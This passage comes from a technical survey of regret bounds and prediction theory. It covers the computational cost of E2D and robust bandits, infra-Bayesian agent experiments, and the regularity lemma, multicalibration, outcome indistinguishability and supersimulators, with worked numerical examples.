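For L = 10, S = 10 and A = 5, this is 50 million episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, both bounds are 0.1 per episode at that point, and the new bound is smaller only after it. The new bound falls to 0.01 per episode after 5 billion episodes, and the old one after 50 billion. With 100 states and 10 actions, the new bound is larger for the first 10¹⁵ episodes.

### What the agent has to compute

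Appel and Kosoy do not address how long E2D takes to run. The running time is manageable when the lists of actions and hypotheses are short. For any fixed γ, finding the best p in the offset form is a linear program, which standard algorithms can solve quickly if the distances are easy to compute.

In a decision process, however, an "action" is a policy for a whole episode. With 10 steps, 10 states and 5 actions, there are 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, deterministic policies. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves regret that grows like √T in this setting and depends only polynomially on L, S and A. Such an algorithm exists for an agent that sees its opponent's actions, but the opponent here is imaginary, so the agent cannot observe what it does.

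Tian and colleagues' method has the worse rate but needs little computation, so it may be the better choice for an agent with limited computing power, even after 50 million episodes. E2D has the explicit bounds that critics found missing from logical induction, but it shares LIA's other weakness, because its guarantees also ignore how much computation each step takes.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study this problem for linear bandits. They call a learner efficient if it runs in time polynomial in T and the problem size n, and if its regret is at most T^(1−α) times a polynomial in n, for some fixed α > 0.

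Requiring only that the average regret tend to zero would be too weak, because a learner that needs exponential computation could meet the requirement. A learner that needs 2ⁿ steps could act at random until round 2ⁿ, by which time 2ⁿ steps are polynomial in the number of rounds. Its average regret would still tend to zero. The explicit rate rules out this strategy, because acting at random for 2ⁿ rounds accumulates more regret than the rate allows.

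Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for a special case of IUCB's setting, in which the arms form one ball and the outcomes form another. Their first version plays one arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes. It keeps an ellipsoid that represents which average outcomes seem possible for each arm, and chooses the arm with the best worst case inside it. The ellipsoid starts small and grows only when an average falls outside it, so the learner is optimistic wherever it has not yet observed a bad outcome.

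The number of blocks that enlarge the ellipsoid is only about log n, and each costs at most on the order of n. In every other block, the learner receives what it expected, apart from random noise that costs about √n. There are about T/n such blocks, so the total regret is of order

n·log n + T/√n

which is smallest at about n = T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that means blocks of 10,000 and a regret of order 10,000, ignoring logarithms and constants.

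The second version stops a block as soon as the outcomes differ enough from what the learner expected, instead of waiting for n rounds. This reduces the regret to order √T, or 1,000 for a million rounds. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement after Kosoy and Pathak gave it their notes.

The hardest computation is finding the arm with the best worst case. Kosoy and Pathak turn this into a maximization problem with at most nine quadratic constraints, regardless of the number of dimensions, and an existing algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time.

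Each of three small changes to the setting makes finding the best arm NP-hard, even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. The first replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. A simplex is the natural shape for a finite list of outcomes, because the average outcome is then a list of probabilities that add up to 1. The second lets the arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces. The third makes the hypotheses' equations slightly more complicated. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

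These results affect how to interpret robust regret for a bounded agent. The benchmark V(H) is the reward an agent with unlimited computing power could guarantee if it knew H. If no efficient algorithm can find the arm that achieves it, a bounded agent may have high regret without having made any avoidable mistake. Optimal polynomial-time estimators do not have this problem, because they are compared only with other polynomial-time algorithms. A similar benchmark for decisions would compare an agent's reward with that of the best policy it could feasibly find.

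### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues present what they call the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. The agent stores its belief as a finite list of the corners of a convex set, updates each corner after an observation, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. It does not use RUE or E2D, and it handles only problems in which actions do not change the state of the world.

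As a check, they gave the agent a belief with a single corner, and therefore no imprecision. In four ordinary bandit problems, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses.

Aryal and colleagues then tested a bandit in which arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its expected regret is at most 0.3 per round, which occurs when the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. A Bayesian agent certain that arm 1 is better could have a regret of 0.5 per round. The comparison is weak because the Bayesian agents' priors put all their probability on one corner of the permitted range. As they acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would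 also choose arm 2.

The agent also did well in a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. Taking only the opaque box is better if the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, and the agent switched to doing so at that threshold. However, it knew the rewards and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

In the most informative experiment, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm is a trap because it also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The published figures are for runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, so each pull of that arm in a risky world adds 9.6 to expected regret. The Bayesian agents start with a prior probability that the world is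 risky. Some of them choose the action with the highest expected reward, while others use posterior sampling. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to the world being risky and assumes the worst.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
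| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Posterior sampling, prior 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Posterior sampling, prior 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Posterior sampling, prior 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior, but avoided the losses of one with a badly wrong prior. The drawback was high regret when almost all worlds were safe. Its median regret was then 39.6, and the largest possible in a safe world is 40, so it pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

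This experiment measures regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true world, a stricter standard than robust regret. An agent that can't rule out a trap can guarantee only 0.3 per pull, and the infra-Bayesian agent achieved about that. The experiment therefore illustrates the worst-case decision rule more than it tests any of the regret bounds. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and they leave larger hypothesis classes and problems with several steps to future work.

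### Uncertainty about computations

Kosoy announced the work on E2D in April 2025. Appel and Kosoy saw it as a close link between infra-Bayesianism and logical induction, because the agent forms its beliefs in a market and then acts on them. But they said that a fuller treatment of logical uncertainty "requires introducing metacognition", meaning that the agent should also learn about its own computations.

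Kosoy had outlined such an agent in a 2023 talk. It can run programs, as in Turing reinforcement learning, and its hypotheses are imprecise beliefs about the outside world and the programs together. A hypothesis may allow a program to have an output that is actually impossible, if the outputs satisfy some consistency conditions that are weak enough for learning to be feasible.

The difficulty is choosing the right benchmark for regret. Suppose that the code of a lock is the output of a program that takes an hour to run. If the benchmark ignores the agent's access to a computer, an agent that knows only this rule can't guarantee opening the lock, so an agent that never opens it may have no regret. If the benchmark assumes that the agent already knows what every program outputs, the agent should open the lock at once, which is infeasible. Kosoy's benchmark, which lies between these two, is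 the reward that an agent could guarantee if it knew the rule and could run the program, so the agent should open the lock after about an hour.

Kosoy also suggests that such an agent could deal with traps by simulating its possible futures before it acts. In a simulation, it could look for simple rules about which actions are safe, without risking a fatal mistake.

These ideas are still a research programme. Kosoy, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding proposal, lists metacognitive agents among three main areas of work and expects them to explain logical uncertainty, but does not cite a regret bound for them. Kosoy also conjectures that for every true hypothesis about the outputs of programs, there is a more informative true hypothesis that cannot be obtained by adding finitely many observations to the first. If so, such an agent would never run out of mathematical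 patterns to discover, however many individual facts it memorized. Kosoy considers the conjecture very probable but has not proved it.

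## 2009 to 2026: Predictors that pass every test in a class, with bounds on their size

The regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents do not limit an agent's errors about programs it has not run. Complexity theory has explicit bounds on such errors. The central result, from Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan's 2009 paper *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, is older than any of the theories described so far.

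Their regularity lemma applies to any function f with values between 0 and 1, however hard it is to compute. Fix a distribution over questions, a class of tests with values between −1 and 1, and a margin ε. Then there is a predictor h, built from a limited number of these tests, such that for every test S in the class,

|E[(f − h)·S]| ≤ ε

The name comes from a theorem of Szemerédi's, which splits any large, dense network into a few parts between which the links look random.

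### Correcting a predictor until it passes

The algorithm that builds h starts by predicting 1/2 for every question. If h fails a test S because the average of (f − h)·S is above ε, the algorithm replaces h with h + ε·S. If the average is below −ε, it replaces h with h − ε·S. It then sets any prediction below 0 to 0 and any prediction above 1 to 1, and repeats until h passes every test.

Each correction reduces the squared error. In the first case,

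E[(f − h − ε·S)²] = E[(f − h)²] − 2ε·E[(f − h)·S] + ε²·E[S²]

Because h failed the test, the middle term subtracts more than 2ε². The last term adds at most ε², so the squared error falls by more than ε². Clipping the predictions to the range from 0 to 1 cannot increase the error, since f lies in that range. The error was at most 1/4 at the start, so there can be at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 100 when ε = 0.05. Trevisan and colleagues let f range from −1 to 1 and start at 0, which gives 1/ε² corrections, the same bound on a different scale.

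In the earlier example, a question is the product of two random primes, and the answer is 1 if both primes end in the same digit. Suppose one of the tests is 1 if the product ends in 3 or 7, and 0 otherwise. Half the products end in 3 or 7, and their answer is always 0, so the initial prediction of 1/2 gives this test an average of −0.25. Each correction lowers the prediction for these products by 0.05. After eight corrections the prediction is 0.1 and the average is −0.05, so h passes. If the other tests can use only the last digit, h passes them too. The squared error of h has fallen from 0.25 to 0.13, close to the 0.125 of the best estimate based on the last digit.

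### What the explicit bound costs

The condition on h is Kosoy's orthogonality condition for optimal estimators, with a fixed class of tests and a single explicit margin. Kosoy's margin is small only asymptotically. The regularity lemma gives a bound for questions of one fixed size.

The correction argument also limits the size of the predictor. Suppose the tests are all the circuits with at most m logic gates. For ε = 0.05, h runs at most 100 of them and combines the results, so it needs roughly 100m gates, however complex f is. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) cites a proof that any predictor that uses the tests only as black boxes needs on the order of 1/ε² calls to them. For such predictors, the correction argument is therefore the best possible up to a constant factor.

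However, h is larger than the tests it passes, and it might fail a larger test. Trevisan and colleagues show that this is unavoidable if one fixes the predictor's size before choosing f. They choose f at random from a family of functions slightly too complex for circuits of that size, so that every such circuit is almost uncorrelated with f. But a moderately larger circuit can compute f exactly, and every predictor of the original size fails when f itself is the test.

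The guarantee against competitors is also weaker than Kosoy's. Kosoy proves that an orthogonal estimator P is optimal by using the difference between P and a competitor as a test, but here that difference may be too complex to belong to the class. For yes-or-no answers, Trevisan and colleagues instead prove that the average absolute error of h is at most twice that of any function in the class, plus ε.

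Finally, choosing the corrections requires information about f. With a million tests, specifying one test and a direction takes 21 bits, so 100 corrections take 2,100 bits. In Kosoy's terms, these bits are advice.

### Calibration within every group

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a stronger condition, multicalibration, to address a problem of fairness. Suppose a lender assigns every member of a community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. The predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole, but they harm the members who are likely to repay. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a large class, such as all groups that small circuits can pick out. In each group, after setting aside a small fraction of the members, the average of f among those who receive a prediction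 v must be within α of v.

If the tests are groups, the regularity lemma only ensures that predictions are right on average in each group, a condition called multiaccuracy. For example, suppose half of a group gets a prediction of 0.9 when the correct value is 0.7, and the other half gets 0.3 when the correct value is 0.5. The average prediction and the average correct value are both 0.6, but the prediction for each half is off by 0.2.

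Multicalibration also has a proof by correction. Each step adjusts the predictions for those members of one group who share a predicted value. Suppose every group makes up at least a fraction γ of the population, and the algorithm rounds predictions to multiples of α. There are then about 1/α possible values. The algorithm can ignore any value that applies to less than α² of a group, because such values together cover only about α of it. Each correction then changes the predictions for at least α²γ of the population by about α, and reduces the squared error by at least the order of

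α² × α²γ = α⁴γ

The number of corrections is thus at most of order 1/(α⁴γ), and the predictor's size is at most of order m/(α⁴γ). For α = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, ignoring constants, these bounds are 1.6 million corrections and a size of 1.6 million times m.

The stronger condition allows a better comparison with competitors. For any set of predictors, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that some multicalibrated predictor has an average squared distance from f within 6α of the best in the set. If the set contains all predictors with at most m gates, the multicalibrated predictor is close to an optimal estimator, with explicit bounds on its error and size. With α = 0.01, it comes within 0.06 of the best, but its size is of order 10⁸·m/γ.

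They also show how to learn the predictor from random questions with answers. For N groups, the number of samples is of order

log N / (α^(11/2)·γ^(3/2))

For a million groups and the same α = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, this is about six billion, ignoring constants. The running time is a more serious problem, because it is proportional to N, and the number of circuits with m gates grows exponentially with m. Kosoy's program-search estimator has the same difficulty with long programs. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under cryptographic assumptions, any algorithm must in general take time at least some fixed power of N. A small, fast predictor may therefore exist but take far too long to find. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* notes that learning can be hard even when f itself belongs to the class of tests.

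### Telling real answers from simulated ones

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, start from a different definition. To simulate an answer to a question x, flip a coin that gives 1 with probability h(x). A test A receives the question with either the real answer or a simulated one, and outputs 0 or 1. The predictor passes if A's probability of outputting 1 differs by at most ε between the two cases. Changing the answer from 0 to 1 changes A's output by A(x, 1) − A(x, 0), so the difference between the two cases is

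E[(f − h)·(A(x, 1) − A(x, 0))]

This is the quantity in the regularity lemma, with A(x, 1) − A(x, 0) as the test S.

A predictor can pass every test even when the real answers aren't random. For example, one that always predicts 1/2 for a hard-core bit passes every efficient test. Dwork and colleagues point out that a predictor that passes every test can still be far from the truth.

They define four levels of access to the predictor. Their example is a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. In the table, m is the size of the tests, d is the length of a question in bits, and c is a constant that can differ from row to row.

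| Access | What the test sees | Upper bound on predictor size |
|---|---|---|
| None | The question and an answer | c·m/ε² |
| Sample | Also the prediction for that question | c·m/ε² or more, depending on the definition |
| Oracle | Also predictions for up to q questions of its choice | m·q^(c/ε²) |
| Code | Also the predictor's program | d^(2^(c/ε²)) |

A predictor that passes with no access is essentially multiaccurate, and one that passes with sample access is essentially multicalibrated. Dwork and colleagues state a bound of order m/ε² for both. But in *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) note that all known constructions of multicalibrated predictors need a power of 1/ε greater than 2, and that a strict version of the definition needs the fourth power.

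Oracle access requires a much larger predictor because each correction adds a test that queries the current predictor. If each test makes q queries, the new predictor has to contain q copies of the old one, so its size grows by a factor of about q with each correction. With two queries per test and 100 corrections, the total growth is a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Some of this growth is unavoidable if certain counting problems are as hard as they seem. Dwork and colleagues arrange problems in levels, so that the answers at one level make the next level easy to solve. One test checks the predictor's answers at the lowest level directly. Each higher level has a test that checks the predictor's answers there using its answers from the level below. Every test is fast, but a predictor that passes all of them has to solve the hardest problems. Making a predictor's answers correct relative to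 one another can therefore be nearly as hard as computing the correct answers.

### Hard functions as a few biased coins

*Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* applies these results to computational hardness. Grouping questions by the prediction they receive from a multicalibrated predictor with margin ε divides them into about 1/ε parts. Within each part, except very small ones, no test in the class can distinguish f from a coin with a fixed bias, however complex f is.

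The paper uses this to strengthen Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma. In Holenstein's improved form of the lemma, if every efficient algorithm gets at least a fraction δ of the answers wrong, then efficient algorithms can barely do better than guessing on some set containing a fraction 2δ of all questions. The new version finds such a set within each part. In a part where 20% of the answers are 1, the set contains 40% of that part's questions, with about equal numbers of zeros and ones.

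In the example with two primes, suppose again that efficient algorithms can use only the last digit of the product. Products ending in 1 or 9 form one part, where half the answers are 1, so the hard set is the entire part. Products ending in 3 or 7 form the other part, where every answer is 0, so there is no hard set. Half of all questions are therefore hard. This agrees with the older lemma, because the best efficient guess is wrong for a quarter of all products.

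### How many samples multicalibration needs

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that keeping multicalibration error below ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better in general. A group's error is the sum of the sizes of the average biases at each predicted value, weighted by how often that value occurs in the group. The multicalibration error is the largest error of any group. The upper bound on the number of samples depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm.

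For ε = 0.05, 1/ε³ is 8,000. By the same measure, the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs on the order of 1/ε⁷ samples, or 1.28 billion, and methods from 2022 and 2023 need 1/ε⁴, or 160,000. These figures leave out constants and logarithms. The best current methods randomize their predictions, so they may answer the same question differently on different occasions.

Ordinary calibration takes about 1/ε² samples, or 400 when ε is 0.05, because a predictor can give the overall average as its answer to every question. The proof that multicalibration is harder uses a function that rises in about 1/ε steps and a small family of groups that force the predictor to find the height of each step. Measuring each height to within about ε takes about 1/ε² samples, so 20 steps take about 8,000. If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, 1/ε² samples are again enough, because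 the predictor can divide the population by group membership and use the average in each division, though ten groups may produce 1,024 divisions. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds for another class of statistics.

Similar bounds hold for a forecaster that sees the answers one at a time, even if an adversary chooses them. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that a total error of order T^(2/3) after T rounds is unavoidable. The best known algorithms achieve this bound up to logarithmic factors. After a million rounds, the error is of order 10,000, or 0.01 per round. For ordinary calibration, the best known algorithms have a slightly smaller exponent.

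Unlike RUE's bound on inaccuracy, these guarantees do not require a true hypothesis, so they also apply to the digits of π. Suppose the forecaster predicts whether each new digit is a 7, and about a tenth of the digits are 7s among the rounds with any given forecast. A forecast of 0.3 is off by 0.2 on average, and the bound limits the total of these errors. After a million rounds, the forecasts can differ from 0.1 by only about 0.01 on average, ignoring constants and logarithms. Garrabrant and colleagues prove convergence to the same 0.1 without a rate, but their setting allows proofs to arrive long after the forecast, whereas this forecaster sees each answer at the end of the round.

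### Predictors that pass tests larger than themselves

Trevisan and colleagues showed that a predictor of a size fixed in advance can't pass all tests much larger than itself. Dwork and Tankala avoid this limit by letting the size depend on f. They prove that for any f and any power k, there is a size s and a predictor with at most s gates that passes every test with up to sᵏ gates. They call this predictor a supersimulator and trace the idea to Dwork and colleagues' construction for code access.

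The proof uses the same corrections, but the class of tests grows with the predictor. Each correction still lowers the squared error by a fixed amount, so the process must stop. The final predictor then passes every test in the class for its size. Kosoy's existence theorems for optimal estimators use a similar argument.

A supersimulator restores Kosoy's comparison with competitors, because its tests are large enough to compute the predictor itself. If the difference between the predictor and a competitor fits within about sᵏ gates, that difference is an allowed test. The same algebra as for orthogonal estimators then shows that the predictor's squared error is at most 2ε above the competitor's. Because the tests can compute the predictor, it is also approximately calibrated after its outputs are rounded, without a separate correction.

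However, Dwork and Tankala's upper limit on s, which does not depend on f, can be far too large to be of practical use. For questions of n bits, with k = 100 and ε = 0.1, it is n to the power 10³⁰⁰.

### Proofs, coherence and actions

All of these guarantees are averages over questions, so with ε = 0.05, a predictor that satisfies the regularity lemma can be completely wrong on 5% of them. These methods also lack a deductive process. The lemma produces one fixed predictor, which cannot use theorems proved later. Online forecasters learn over time, but only from the answers to earlier questions, so a proof that two open questions have the same answer would not by itself change their forecasts.

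Nor do separate predictions have to cohere on any one question. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are predictors for two incompatible claims, and h₃ is a predictor for the claim that one of them is true. If all three pass the same tests, then

|E[(h₁ + h₂ − h₃)·S]| ≤ 3ε

for every test S. The predictions therefore nearly add up on average, but for a particular question they might be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. One can avoid this by predicting all the claims together, as a distribution over their possible combinations. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) extends the regularity lemma to answers of several bits and adds a form of calibration, but the number of bits can grow only logarithmically with the length of the question. Twenty yes-or-no claims already have about a million combinations, and Dwork and Tankala note that the cost of known multicalibration methods grows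 exponentially with the number of possible answers. A logical inductor, by contrast, eventually has coherent prices for every sentence of its language.

The theorems also do not include actions or rewards. The regularity lemma takes the distribution of questions as given, but an agent's choices affect which questions it faces and which answers it sees. In the five-and-ten problem, a predictor tested only on what happens when the agent takes the five can pass every test and still be wrong about what would happen if the agent took the ten.
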